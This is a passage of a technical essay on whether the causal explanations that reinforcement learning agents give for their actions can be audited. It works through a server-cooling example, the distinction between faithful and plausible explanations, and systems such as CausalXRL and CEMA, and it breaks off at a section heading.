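# Causal explanations given by reinforcement learning agents as they act, and whether they can be audited

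## What the agent claims when it gives a reason

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a sequence of decisions. The software, or agent, acts in an environment, which may be a game, a building, a telephone network or a conversation. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize the total reward over time. It produces a policy, which is a function that takes a state and gives back an action or a probability for each available action. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called an observation.

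In small problems, a policy can be a table or a short list of rules that anyone can read. In large ones, it is usually a neural network, and nobody can look up the rules it uses to pick actions because nobody wrote them. Research in explainable reinforcement learning tries to make such policies understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Some researchers build policies that people can read from the start. Others explain the network after training, sometimes by fitting a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the agent's behaviour.

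Developers also train many current language-model agents by reinforcement learning. For these agents, the state is the text so far, including any tool output, and an action is the next piece of text or the next tool call. In one method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, each response is scored, and the update depends on how the scores compare. A prompt whose responses all get the same score contributes almost nothing to the update, as *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes. Language-model agents can write their reasons in ordinary sentences, whereas a controller for a fan or a radio mast needs an additional mechanism to give reasons at all.

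### Four claims in one line

Suppose an agent shares out radio capacity among the users of a mobile network, and at some step it issues this line: "raised the allocation, triggered by a very low data rate, influence 0.8". Many systems produce explanations of roughly this form, a triggered-action statement with a coefficient. It makes four claims at once:

- The data rate was very low at that step.
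- The agent raised the allocation.
- The low data rate brought about the raise.
- The link between the two has a strength of 0.8.

An auditor can settle the claim about the data rate with a log of observations, provided that somebody has defined "very low" and the sensor worked, and can use a log of actions to settle whether the allocation went up. Neither log can settle the causal claim, because it concerns what the agent would have done at a normal data rate, and the rate at that step was not normal. The 0.8 has no meaning until somebody defines it. It could be a difference between two probabilities, a share of the policy's output, a weight in a surrogate model, or a figure that a language model produced along with the rest of the sentence.

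The trouble is that a reader can check half of the line, find it correct, and extend the credit to the other half.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

The standard way to formalize causal claims is with a structural causal model, which *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates with sailors and scurvy. The model consists of the variables of interest, outside influences that usually go unobserved, a probability distribution over those influences, and one equation for each variable of interest. Each equation determines its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and outside influence. In the example, eating fruit affects the sailors' intake of vitamin C, which affects whether they get scurvy. Fruit does not appear in the equation for scurvy because it affects scurvy only through the vitamin.

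An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Making every sailor eat fruit means replacing the equation that determined diet with "diet = fruit". The resulting probability of health is written P(healthy | do(fruit)). It can differ from P(healthy | fruit), the share of healthy sailors among those who happened to eat fruit, because those sailors may also have been richer and better housed. A factor like wealth that affects both diet and health is an unobserved confounder if nobody recorded it.

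A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a single past case if something had been different. For example, would a sailor who ate meat and fell ill have stayed well if he had eaten fruit instead? Answering this means keeping the outside influences on him the same, changing his diet, and working through the equations again. Deng and colleagues note that data on such questions are generally impossible to collect because the alternative never happened.

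Software offers a partial way around this. If someone has saved the policy, the observation, any memory the policy carried between steps, and the seed of its random number generator, an auditor can rerun the step with one input changed and see what the policy outputs. This is called replay, and it lets the auditor test counterfactuals about the policy by experiment, but not counterfactuals about the environment, such as what would have happened last Tuesday at a lower data rate.

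### A cooling agent

An invented example shows how far apart the possible meanings of "because" can lie. An agent cools a server room by switching a fan on or off. Two readings are available to it at each step, temperature and server load, and each is either high or low. The policy switches the fan on exactly when temperature is high and never reads the load. A log of 100 steps looks like this:

| | Temperature high, fan on | Temperature low, fan off | All steps |
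|---|---|---|---|
| Load high | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Load low | 5 | 45 | 50 |

Suppose someone who has the log but not the policy tries to explain why the fan ran. It ran in 45 of the 50 high-load steps (90%) and 5 of the 50 low-load steps (10%), a difference of 0.8. They write "switched the fan on, triggered by high server load, influence 0.8". The arithmetic is correct, and the log does contain 45 steps in which the load was high and the fan ran.

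But rerunning the policy on the recorded observations with every load reading flipped, and the temperature readings unchanged, produces the same fan action as before in all 100 steps. Flipping only the temperature readings changes the fan action in all 100. The log contains all four combinations of the two binary readings, so this replay covers everything the policy can do. A test this complete is impossible for an agent with hundreds of continuous inputs.

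*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a similar example. Its function returns the first input and ignores the second, and the two inputs always agree in the data. The Shapley value is a common score for how much each input influences the output. When both inputs equal one, the ignored input scores 1/4 if the analyst computes the value from what one input reveals about the other, and zero if the analyst computes it by intervention.

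Whether the sentence about server load is simply false depends on what it is meant to describe, and both the room and the policy matter.

Suppose first that busy servers heat the room. In eight steps out of ten, the temperature follows the load. In the other two, something unrecorded, such as sun on the wall or an open door, makes it high or low with equal chance. These proportions reproduce the table. Moving jobs onto the servers warms the room, which sets off the fan, so the chance that the fan is on rises from 10% to 90%. In this room, "the fan came on because load was high" is true of the world, and 0.8 is the correct size of the effect.

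Now suppose that the hour of the day drives both. At midday customers send more requests and the sun warms the building, while the servers have their own cooling circuit and add nothing to the temperature of the room. Let load follow the hour exactly and let temperature follow it in nine steps out of ten. The table comes out the same. But anyone who shifts jobs away at midday finds the room as warm as before and the fan still running, so the effect of load is zero and the sentence is false of the world too. The hour is an unobserved confounder, and no analysis of the load, temperature and fan columns can tell the two rooms apart. (Both versions leave out the fan's own effect on later temperatures.)

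Even in the room that the servers do heat, 0.8 is an average. A counterfactual question is about a single step, such as whether a lower load would have kept the fan off when load and temperature were both high. In about 40 of the 45 such steps, the temperature was following the load, and in the other five it would have been high anyway, so the probability that a lower load would have kept the fan off is about 0.89. Different equations that fit the same table would give a different probability, which is why counterfactuals require more knowledge of a system than interventions do.

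### World, behaviour, computation

The cooling agent example illustrates two kinds of reason that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech. A reason in the world is a claim about how events in the environment cause other events, including the agent's action. A reason in the behaviour is a claim about how the agent's actions vary with its inputs, regardless of what happens inside it. Janzing and colleagues make the same distinction between the real features of an object and the numbers given to the algorithm. Changing the load on the servers is therefore a different experiment from changing the load reading.

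A third kind of reason, a reason in the computation, is a claim about which internal steps of the policy produced this action. Inputs and outputs alone may not be enough to check it. For example, a second cooling policy could take its left branch when load is high and its right branch when load is low, with both branches starting the fan if temperature is high. It would act the same way as the simple policy on every possible input, and changing the load reading would never change its action. But load would still be part of the computation, because the policy reads it at every step to choose a branch. In a step where load and temperature were both high, the left branch would have started the fan.

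Like the toy two-branch policy, networks can produce the same behavior through different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a network that has feedback loops with one that has none. At the response delay studied, their outputs depend on their inputs in exactly the same way, but a measure of how far their parts form an integrated whole is 0.28 bits for one and zero for the other. Trials that only set the input and read the output can't tell the networks apart, however many are run. Recording from one interior unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

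Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a true answer about the policy does not also answer questions about the environment, even when the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes the model perfectly. Good prediction shows that the model's outputs match what happens, and a good explanation shows what the model relies on. Neither check uses the causal structure of the phenomenon as an input, so the two together cannot establish it. This seems right, and the cooling agent is an example. "Because temperature was high" is a complete account of the simple policy, but it does not tell a reader whether servers heat the room.

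The kind of reason a person needs depends on what they want to do with it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argued this from two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by influence, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from interventions on the model's inputs than when it came from scores that spread credit among correlated features. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. This time, spreading credit among correlated genes gave the better ranking, even though some of those genes were not used by the model. An applicant refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, but a biologist looking for the genes cares little which of several equivalent models training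 produced. Likewise, an engineer planning where to put new servers needs a reason that is true of the world, while an auditor asking what the fan will do if the load sensor fails needs one that is true of the agent's behaviour.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it is true of the process that produced the action. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating the two. They gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome.

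"Triggered by high server load" is a very plausible explanation, because technicians have felt the heat that comes off a busy rack. In one of the two rooms it is also physically correct, but that does not make it faithful to how the agent decided. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, according to which the correct grounds for solving a task exist independently of how a given model decides. An explanation can therefore state the correct grounds and still misdescribe the model.

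People therefore cannot test faithfulness by reading explanations and rating them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if the raters already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though every highlight misrepresents how the system reached its answer.

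This matters more with language models because they write well. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that researchers and developers have put too much weight on plausible self-explanations. It conjectures that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, may work against faithful ones. That conjecture needs its own evidence.

Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define. Researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two-branch cooling policy is a counterexample to this assumption. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) similarly concludes that tests which look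 only at outputs measure whether a model is consistent with itself and do not measure its inner process. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's internal steps. "Fan on when temperature is high" is behaviourally faithful to both cooling policies but describes the internal steps of only the simple one.

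Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation of a large model, since an explanation shorter than the model has to leave something out. They would ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and over which inputs. This graded standard is probably the only workable one for neural policies, though it requires whoever issues an explanation to state where it holds.

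### When an outsider can check the reason

An explanation is auditable if somebody other than its maker could find out whether it is true, so even a false explanation can be auditable. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, and *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. A triggered-action statement is auditable when it meets four conditions: the system records the statement at the time of the action, together with the observation, the policy version and the seed; somebody defines the coefficient; the statement implies a prediction that could fail; and an outsider can test that prediction.

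An auditor needs the record to replay a decision. If the cooling log had kept load and fan but not temperature, nobody could rebuild the observations or notice that temperature fully explains when the fan runs. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a modest general version of this for language-model agents: if every relevant entry lacks a field that a rule requires, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule, however many other events the log holds. The record must include the policy version because developers retrain agents, and an auditor who replays a March action on April's network is testing a different agent. It must also include the seed if the policy picks actions at random. Suppose the policy starts the fan with probability 0.9 in a hot room, and an auditor flips the load reading and finds that the fan stays off. Without the original seed,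 the auditor can't tell whether the load or an unlucky draw kept it off. The agent's stated reason must also be recorded when it acts, since anyone who writes the reason afterwards can fit it to how things turned out.

An accurate record of an agent's actions does not explain why it took them. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight policies on each of two standard control tasks and kept their logs in a hash chain, where each entry includes a digest of the previous one so that later edits can be detected. Liu reran the recorded actions in the environment from the recorded seeds and confirmed that the logs matched what had run. Liu states that this verifies the record but does not establish why the policy acted or whether the recorder was honest.

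The coefficient needs a definition because several are possible for the same agent over the same 100 steps. These definitions give the following values for the cooling agent's load.

| What the number measures | Value |
|---|---|
| Difference in how often the fan ran, high-load against low-load steps | 0.8 |
| Change in the action when an auditor flips the load reading alone | 0 |
| Effect of changing the actual load, if load heats the room | 0.8 |
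| Effect of changing the actual load, if the hour drives both | 0 |
| Share of steps with both readings high in which lower load would have kept the fan off, if load heats the room as above | about 0.89 |

An unlabelled 0.8 could be correct for the first or third row, or badly wrong for the second. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that when inputs are correlated, as they usually are, scores from interventions can differ widely from scores from conditional averages. Chen and colleagues found this difference in real health data. Their model of five-year mortality did not use body mass index, so the interventional score gave the index no importance, but the conditional score gave it some. A usable definition states what varies, what it varies from, which output responds, and which steps the analyst averages over.

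An auditor can test a reason only if it rules out some possible result. "The agent acted because conditions were demanding" is compatible with any replay result. "Triggered by high load", as a reason in the behaviour, predicts that the fan stays off when the auditor sets the load reading to low. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) makes testable predictions of this sort part of the definition of a valid explanation of a network's mechanism. The prediction has to go beyond the data behind the statement. The 0.8 came from the fan running in 90% of high-load steps, so counting those steps again would not test it. Liu's results show that a summary of logs can do badly on new cases. The condition–action rules that Liu extracted from different policies overlapped substantially, by 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the policies chose the same action in only 51.4% of fresh states, which Liu could not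 distinguish from chance. The results come from small tasks in a single-author preprint, but triggered-action statements have much the same form as those rules.

A prediction about one step should specify what happens to the other inputs, and a claim that a policy ignores an input needs tests on many steps. Suppose a third cooling policy starts the fan when either reading is high. When both are high, flipping just one leaves the fan on, so a careless auditor might conclude that neither matters. The five steps with high load and low temperature show that load does matter, because flipping it to low stops the fan.

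If only the agent's maker can run the test, an outsider ends up checking the maker's account of it. To check a reason about the agent's behaviour, the outsider needs to be able to run the policy on altered inputs. A reason about its computation requires some view of the internals, and a reason about the world requires either an experiment in the environment or independent knowledge of how it works. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds two requirements for claims about whether an agent kept to a stated rule, and both also apply to the reasons an agent gives. The parties must fix the audit's decision rule before anyone opens the records, and they must name who wrote each record, since an agent's own log may leave things out. The paper allows a claim to be judged supported, contradicted or undecidable, and in the last case the auditor names the missing record.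 Under this scheme, a single replay contradicts "triggered by high server load" as a reason about behaviour. As a reason about the world, it remains undecidable from the log until somebody moves jobs off the servers and reads the thermometer.

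## Systems that take the reason from a causal model of the environment

An engineer who knows that busy servers heat the room can infer from a log of server load, temperature and fan activity why the fan ran. Several research groups have tried to give software similar knowledge through a causal model of the agent's environment, which a program can use to work out a reason for the agent's action.

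### The action influence model

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) introduced the action influence model, which designers of later systems have mostly extended or disputed. It is a structural causal model drawn as a graph, with an action attached to each arrow from cause to effect, so a variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. The running example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build economies and armies to destroy each other. The agent has four actions and nine state variables. Its army size depends on its supply depots and barracks only when it trains marines, so those two variables are inputs to the equation for army size under that action.

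The researchers drew the graph by hand and fitted the equations by regression while the agent trained. Each stored step of play updated only the equations for the action taken in that step.

To answer "why did you do A?", the program follows the arrows from A until it reaches variables that bring reward. A long chain would overwhelm a reader, so the program reports only the variable that the action changes directly, the reward variables, and the variables immediately before those. To answer "why A and not B?", it needs a chain for each action. For example, a spectator might ask why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks.

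1. The program reads the current state: 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks, 22 army units, 10 enemy units destroyed and 7 enemy buildings destroyed.
2. It follows the arrows from "build supply depot" through depots and army size to destroyed units and buildings.
3. It follows the arrows from "build barracks" through barracks and army size to the same two goals.
4. It works out a state in which building a barracks would have been the right choice. That state has 3 depots, and the other values are the same.
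5. It keeps the difference, 1 depot against 3, and fills in a template. The answer is that building a supply depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

The final sentence omits the 1 and the 3, which are the part an auditor could test. An auditor could set the number of depots to 3 in the recorded observation and rerun the policy to see whether it now builds a barracks. Step 4 is also looser than the paper's formal definition, in which the program simulates forward the variables that follow from the barracks. Depots are not among those variables, so someone who rebuilt the system from the definition might never get the 3.

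A more basic problem is that no step uses the policy. The graph and the equations describe how the game responds to actions, so the reason they provide comes from the game, not the agent. To connect that reason to the agent's choice, Madumal and colleagues assume that the agent tries to play optimally and so takes the action with the largest corrective effect. Their test of the models relies on the same assumption. For each equation, the program predicts the variable's next value and measures how far it is from the current value. It then predicts that the agent will take the action whose equation gives the largest difference. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three ways of fitting the equations.

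| Environment | State variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

Madumal and colleagues attribute the high score in StarCraft II to its clear causal structure, and the low score in BipedalWalker to continuous actions, which their model cannot handle accurately. They do not give a score for always guessing the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how much of the 94.7% is due to the model. In LunarLander, even the best equations predicted the wrong action in more than a quarter of steps.

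*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by the same four researchers, adds the agent's policy to the explanation. A decision tree represents the policy, and a recurrent neural network predicts which later action the present one makes possible. The researchers added the later action after collecting 240 explanations that people had written about StarCraft agents, most of which mentioned something the agent would do next. The new explanations contain a claim about the agent's behaviour, based on a surrogate for its policy, as well as a claim about the game.

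### Learning the graph from data

Madumal and colleagues name the hand-drawn graph as a weakness of their approach. Whoever draws it has to understand the environment well enough, and any mistakes in the graph carry over into the explanations. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learned the graph from recorded play instead. Their program tests whether each input (a state variable or an action) still carries information about each output (a variable at the next step) once all the other inputs are known. If it does, the program draws an arrow from that input to that output. For each output, a small neural network then learns the equation, using only the inputs with arrows to that output.

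These networks also assign each arrow from a state variable a number between 0 and 1, called an influence weight. The weight comes from attention, a mechanism by which a network learns how much to use each input. For each output, the weights of the state variables and the action add up to 1.

If such a weight appeared in a triggered-action statement, most readers would probably misunderstand it. It measures how much the next value of one variable depends on the current value of another, not what led the policy to act. By design, the weight is also the same every time the agent takes a given action, whatever the state, so a reader could not learn from an "influence 0.8" of this kind what was special about the moment of decision.

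Each explanation is a chain of variables across time steps. The program uses the learned model and the policy to simulate several steps ahead, links variables at successive steps wherever the weight passes a threshold, and keeps the paths that end in reward. In one StarCraft II task, the agent earns a point for every marine it produces. The chain for "build a supply depot" runs through barracks, which the agent cannot build without a depot, and through the limit that depots place on the number of marines. A reader can learn from this chain what the depot is for, but not what condition triggered the action.

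Yu and colleagues checked the graphs in a simple environment with known dependencies and deliberately misleading correlations. Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies. Attention without the independence tests recovered 90.0%, and in the StarCraft task it produced claims such as that the number of depots grows naturally with time.

In StarCraft, the full method still missed an arrow that any player would draw, from the number of workers to the amount of money. The researchers say the agent had not explored building more workers enough for the link to show up in the data. In LunarLander, no arrow led into the variable for whether the craft had come to rest, and they concluded that resting was not important to the policy. The missing arrow in StarCraft is a reason to doubt that conclusion, because an arrow can also be absent when the data is too limited to show the link.

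They also argue that their explanations are more faithful because an agent can train on experience simulated by the same model that later explains it. Agents they trained this way earned rewards close to those of agents trained with denser, unreadable models. Sharing a model should make the policy and the explanation more likely to reflect the same account of how the game works. But the trained policy is a separate network that maps states to actions without using the graph, so it could have learned a shortcut that the graph does not contain.

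### CausalXRL

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, aims to show an agent's strategy. Its arrows connect features chosen by experts, rather than being tied to actions as in an action influence model. The main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid in which one agent commands many units at once. The paper argues that a spectator would learn little from an action influence model of this game. An arrow from "our attackers" to "enemy base" would appear whenever attackers destroy a base, because attacking is all those units can do.

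For MicroRTS, the features are the numbers of units of each type on each side, while the raw state has 27 features for each of the 256 cells. In the paper's procedure for choosing features, experts propose them independently, debate the disputed ones using replay clips, and then vote. A program replays recorded episodes and stores the feature values whenever any of them changes.

It then fits a model for every ordered pair of features. The model predicts how much the target feature will change by the next stored step, given the source feature and all the others. Zhang and colleagues use Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and return a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one. The effect of the source on the target is

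f(1, x) − f(0, x)

where f is the model's prediction, x stands for the values of all the other features, and 1 and 0 are two settings of the source. The program has already rescaled numerical features, so for a unit count 0 means an average number of units and 1 means one standard deviation more. It draws many samples of this effect and keeps the arrow only if the central 95% of them exclude zero.

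The procedure produces a global graph with unweighted arrows when it is applied to all the recorded episodes. For a single game state, it produces a local graph that explains the agent's situation at that moment, with each arrow weighted by the mean effect.

In the paper's example, the agent plays blue, and one of its workers is building a barracks while red is already producing a Heavy, a strong close-range fighter. The local graph has a positive arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and negative arrows from blue Ranged units and blue Heavies to red Heavies. Blue Ranged units and blue Heavies also have negative arrows to each other, which Zhang and colleagues read as a trade-off in what the agent produces. They conclude that building a barracks and then Ranged units is a promising way to hold red back, because the arrow to red Heavies has a weight of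 −0.88 from blue Ranged units and −0.55 from blue Heavies. A few steps later, a new Ranged unit destroys a red Heavy. When they simulated producing more blue Heavies instead, one of those also destroyed a red Heavy.

Both outcomes fit the signs of the arrows but do not support the weights, because each kind of unit made the kill. As the algorithm is written, a weight of −0.88 means that the target would change by 0.88 units less (or fall by 0.88 units more) if the source count were one standard deviation above average. The example does not include a check of that figure. The trade-off is also uncertain, because both arrows between blue Ranged and blue Heavy units disappeared from the global graph when the researchers tightened the range from 95% to 99%.

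Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the recorded episodes, and say that they do not aim to recover the policy's internal reasoning or neural computations, so an arrow cannot be read as a reason in the computation. An arrow could give either of the other two kinds of reason, and the graph seems to mix them. "More Ranged units, fewer red Heavies" depends mostly on the rules of the game and the opponent, so it is a reason in the world. "More Heavies, fewer new Ranged units" depends largely on how this agent spends its resources, and a different policy could reverse it.

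### Confounders outside the chosen features

The formula gives a causal effect only if x contains everything that influences both the source and the target, an assumption statisticians call conditional ignorability. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption by saying that "all relevant state variables are included in the representation pool". But in MicroRTS the pool contains the counts that experts picked. These counts omit where units stand and how damaged they are, both of which the policy has access to.

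If red's Heavies advance on the blue base, blue might respond by producing Ranged units, and red might lose Heavies because they have come within reach of fighters that blue already had. The advance would explain both changes, yet the regression would attribute some of red's losses to the new Ranged units. The researchers added elapsed time as a feature because things that tend to happen at the same stage of a game can look causally linked, but position remains a confounder.

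The choice of features can change the result, as the cooling agent from the previous section shows. If the method has both load and temperature, it compares steps at the same temperature, finds that load makes no difference to the fan, and draws no arrow. If an expert leaves temperature out, the same formula gives load a weight of 0.8, with a range that excludes zero by a wide margin, and the output contains no warning that a feature is missing.

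### How well CausalXRL predicts actions

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on 200 episodes from each of four environments. The program predicted the agent's action from the features with arrows pointing to that action in the graph, and they compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree. They also compared the time it took to build the graph with the times for PC and FCI, two standard algorithms that rely on independence tests.

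| Environment | Features | Linear model (%) | Decision tree (%) | CausalXRL (%) | PC (s) | FCI (s) | CausalXRL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

CausalXRL did better than the decision tree in every environment except CartPole, the simplest one, but it is unclear whether causality was responsible. CausalXRL predicts with sums of many regression trees, which usually predict better than a single tree even without a causal graph. The same kind of regression trees with access to every feature would have been a better comparison. The researchers also tested only steps where the graph had an arrow into the action, which excludes every step for which the method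 had no reason to offer.

More importantly, the graphs in this test differ from the strategy graphs that a MicroRTS player would see. The test graphs contain the original state features and the action, whereas the strategy graphs connect unit counts and have no node for an action. The 86.0% figure is therefore not evidence for the −0.88 figure.

### Re-simulating the past

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CEMA, a system that explains a self-driving car's decisions in traffic without using a fixed causal graph. A graph of every vehicle's influence on every other would be large and soon out of date. CEMA instead needs a probabilistic model that can simulate the traffic forward from any given moment. The car in their experiments is controlled by a planner that searches through simulated futures, not by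 a trained policy, but the researchers suggest that trained policies could also supply the forward model.

Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA goes back to a point before the lane change and simulates the traffic from there 100 times, sampling new goals and paths for the other drivers each time. The car changes lanes in some simulations and stays in its lane in others. To find the purpose of the manoeuvre, CEMA compares the two groups on each component of the car's reward, such as time to the destination or whether there was a collision. To find what triggered it, CEMA fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the car changed lanes from what the vehicles did, and treats the behaviours with the largest weights as the causes. It does this separately for the period before the lane change and the period from its start onwards, because the same behaviour can encourage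 a lane change at one time and discourage it at another.

In one scenario, another vehicle cut in front of the car and slowed down. CEMA answered that changing lanes would shorten the journey, and that the other vehicle would be slower, decelerate and turn right. The causes it selected agreed with expert explanations in all four scenarios that Gyevnar and colleagues tried. They still agreed when there were many more vehicles on the road (20 vehicles and 180 features in the scenario above). The results changed little when CEMA used fewer simulations or vaguer predictions of the other drivers' behaviour.

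Of the systems in this section, CEMA comes closest to producing a triggered-action statement with a coefficient. The coefficient is a regression weight, which CEMA gets by sampling whole worlds and looking for correlations, not by setting the other vehicle's speed and leaving everything else alone. If vehicles that brake usually turn right as well, the regression has to divide the weight between braking and turning. CEMA ranks causes using a psychological model of how people select them, so it favours the cause a person would mention, a criterion closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

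Re-simulation produces evidence that no log contains, because it shows what the car does when traffic develops differently. Hidden confounders are also less of a problem because the simulator generates everything that happens and an analyst can inspect it. The evidence applies to the real car only if the simulated one makes decisions the same way.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) apply causal models to the agent's own calculation. They mainly study planners, agents that compute a policy from an explicit list of states, rewards and transition probabilities. They write this calculation as a structural causal model whose equations are the planner's own formulas. An explanation can then cite a reward, a probability or a feature of the current state as the cause of an action. For planners, such an explanation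 comes close to identifying what in the computation led to the action.

They use a definition of cause that allows for backup causes. A variable counts as a cause of the action if two conditions hold:

- Changing the variable, perhaps together with some set W of other variables, stops the action from happening.
- If the variable keeps its actual value, the action still happens, whichever members of W change.

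The responsibility of the variable is 1/(1 + |W|), where |W| is the number of other variables that had to change.

One cooling policy starts the fan when either temperature or load is high. If both are high, changing only one of them to low doesn't stop the fan. But once temperature is set to low, load decides whether the fan runs. Load has a responsibility of 1/2 because one other variable had to change first, and the same is true of temperature. Under the policy that reads only temperature, temperature has a responsibility of 1 and load is not a cause. Responsibility scores need not add up to 1, since each reading would have a responsibility of 1 under a policy that required both to be high.

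The number of combinations makes exact computation difficult. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 524,288 possible sets W for each variable. Allowing at most two other variables to change reduces this to 191, but misses every cause with a responsibility below 1/3. The exact algorithm also has to go through the possible values of the variables, and it handles only planning problems with a finite horizon. Nashed and colleagues therefore propose MeanRESP, which can run at different levels of approximation. They derive worst-case bounds on run time for their algorithms and analyse the error rates of approximate MeanRESP.

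They also applied MeanRESP to neural networks and measured how much its results differ from those of methods based on Shapley values. The methods differ in principle because common Shapley methods score single inputs, whereas a cause under the definition above can be a set of variables that must change together. A neural network has no explicit rewards or transition probabilities for an explanation to cite, so when MeanRESP explains a policy trained by reinforcement learning, it is limited to the inputs, and its scores are reasons in the behaviour.

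### The cost of the model and the cost of an answer

An agent in a control loop may have only a fraction of a second to give a reason, so the computation that matters is what remains once the causal model exists.

| System | Work done in advance | Work for each explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues | An expert draws the graph; fitting the equations took between 0.001 and 3.33 seconds | Search the graph and evaluate a few equations |
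| Yu and colleagues | Record play (150,000 samples in LunarLander), test each input against each output, train the networks | Simulate several steps ahead and search for paths to reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts choose features; building the graph took between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds | Evaluate a fitted model for every pair of features |
| Gyevnar and colleagues | Obtain a forward model of the traffic | Run 100 simulations and fit small regressions |
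| Nashed and colleagues | Write the planner's calculation as a causal model | Search for sets of variables that would change the action |

The times in the table for the action influence model and CausalXRL are both for work done in advance, so the fact that CausalXRL is much faster than PC and FCI does not show that it can explain a decision within a control step. The half-second for MicroRTS-Lite is surprisingly short. Fourteen features make 182 ordered pairs, which leaves less than three milliseconds to fit each model, and the figure may not cover all of the fitting.

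Still, evaluating already fitted equations takes little computation, so the graph-based systems look better suited to a fast loop than CEMA, which runs a new batch of simulations for every question. Nashed and colleagues point out that all the work for their explanations could in theory be done in advance, because a finished policy does not change. In practice, there are too many combinations of the action taken and the alternative somebody might ask about, so some of the work can only be done once a question is asked.

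### What predicting the next action can establish

Both Madumal et al. and Zhang et al. support their models by showing that the models predict what the agent does next. If a model of the agent's reasons is wrong about 43% of the agent's actions, as in BipedalWalker, nobody should rely on those reasons. High accuracy shows that the model matches the agent's behaviour in the kinds of situation that were recorded, which helps anyone who wants to anticipate that behaviour under the same conditions.

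Accurate prediction does not show that the model's reasons are right. In CartPole, a decision tree with no causal graph predicted the agent better than CausalXRL did. In the cooling log, the rule "the fan runs when server load is high" predicts the fan correctly in 90 of the 100 steps, which would be a respectable score in either accuracy table above, although the policy never reads the load. If an auditor flips every load reading and reruns the policy, the rule is right in only 10 steps.

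## Systems that compute the coefficient from the policy

A causal model of the environment can show how a game or a road works without showing what the policy responds to. Other systems try to capture this by computing the coefficient from the agent's own decisions. A program can count which actions followed each kind of reading in the past, or rerun the policy on altered inputs. Designers can also build the policy out of coefficients. Counting is the fastest of these approaches but reveals the least about the policy.

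### From a reading to a symbol

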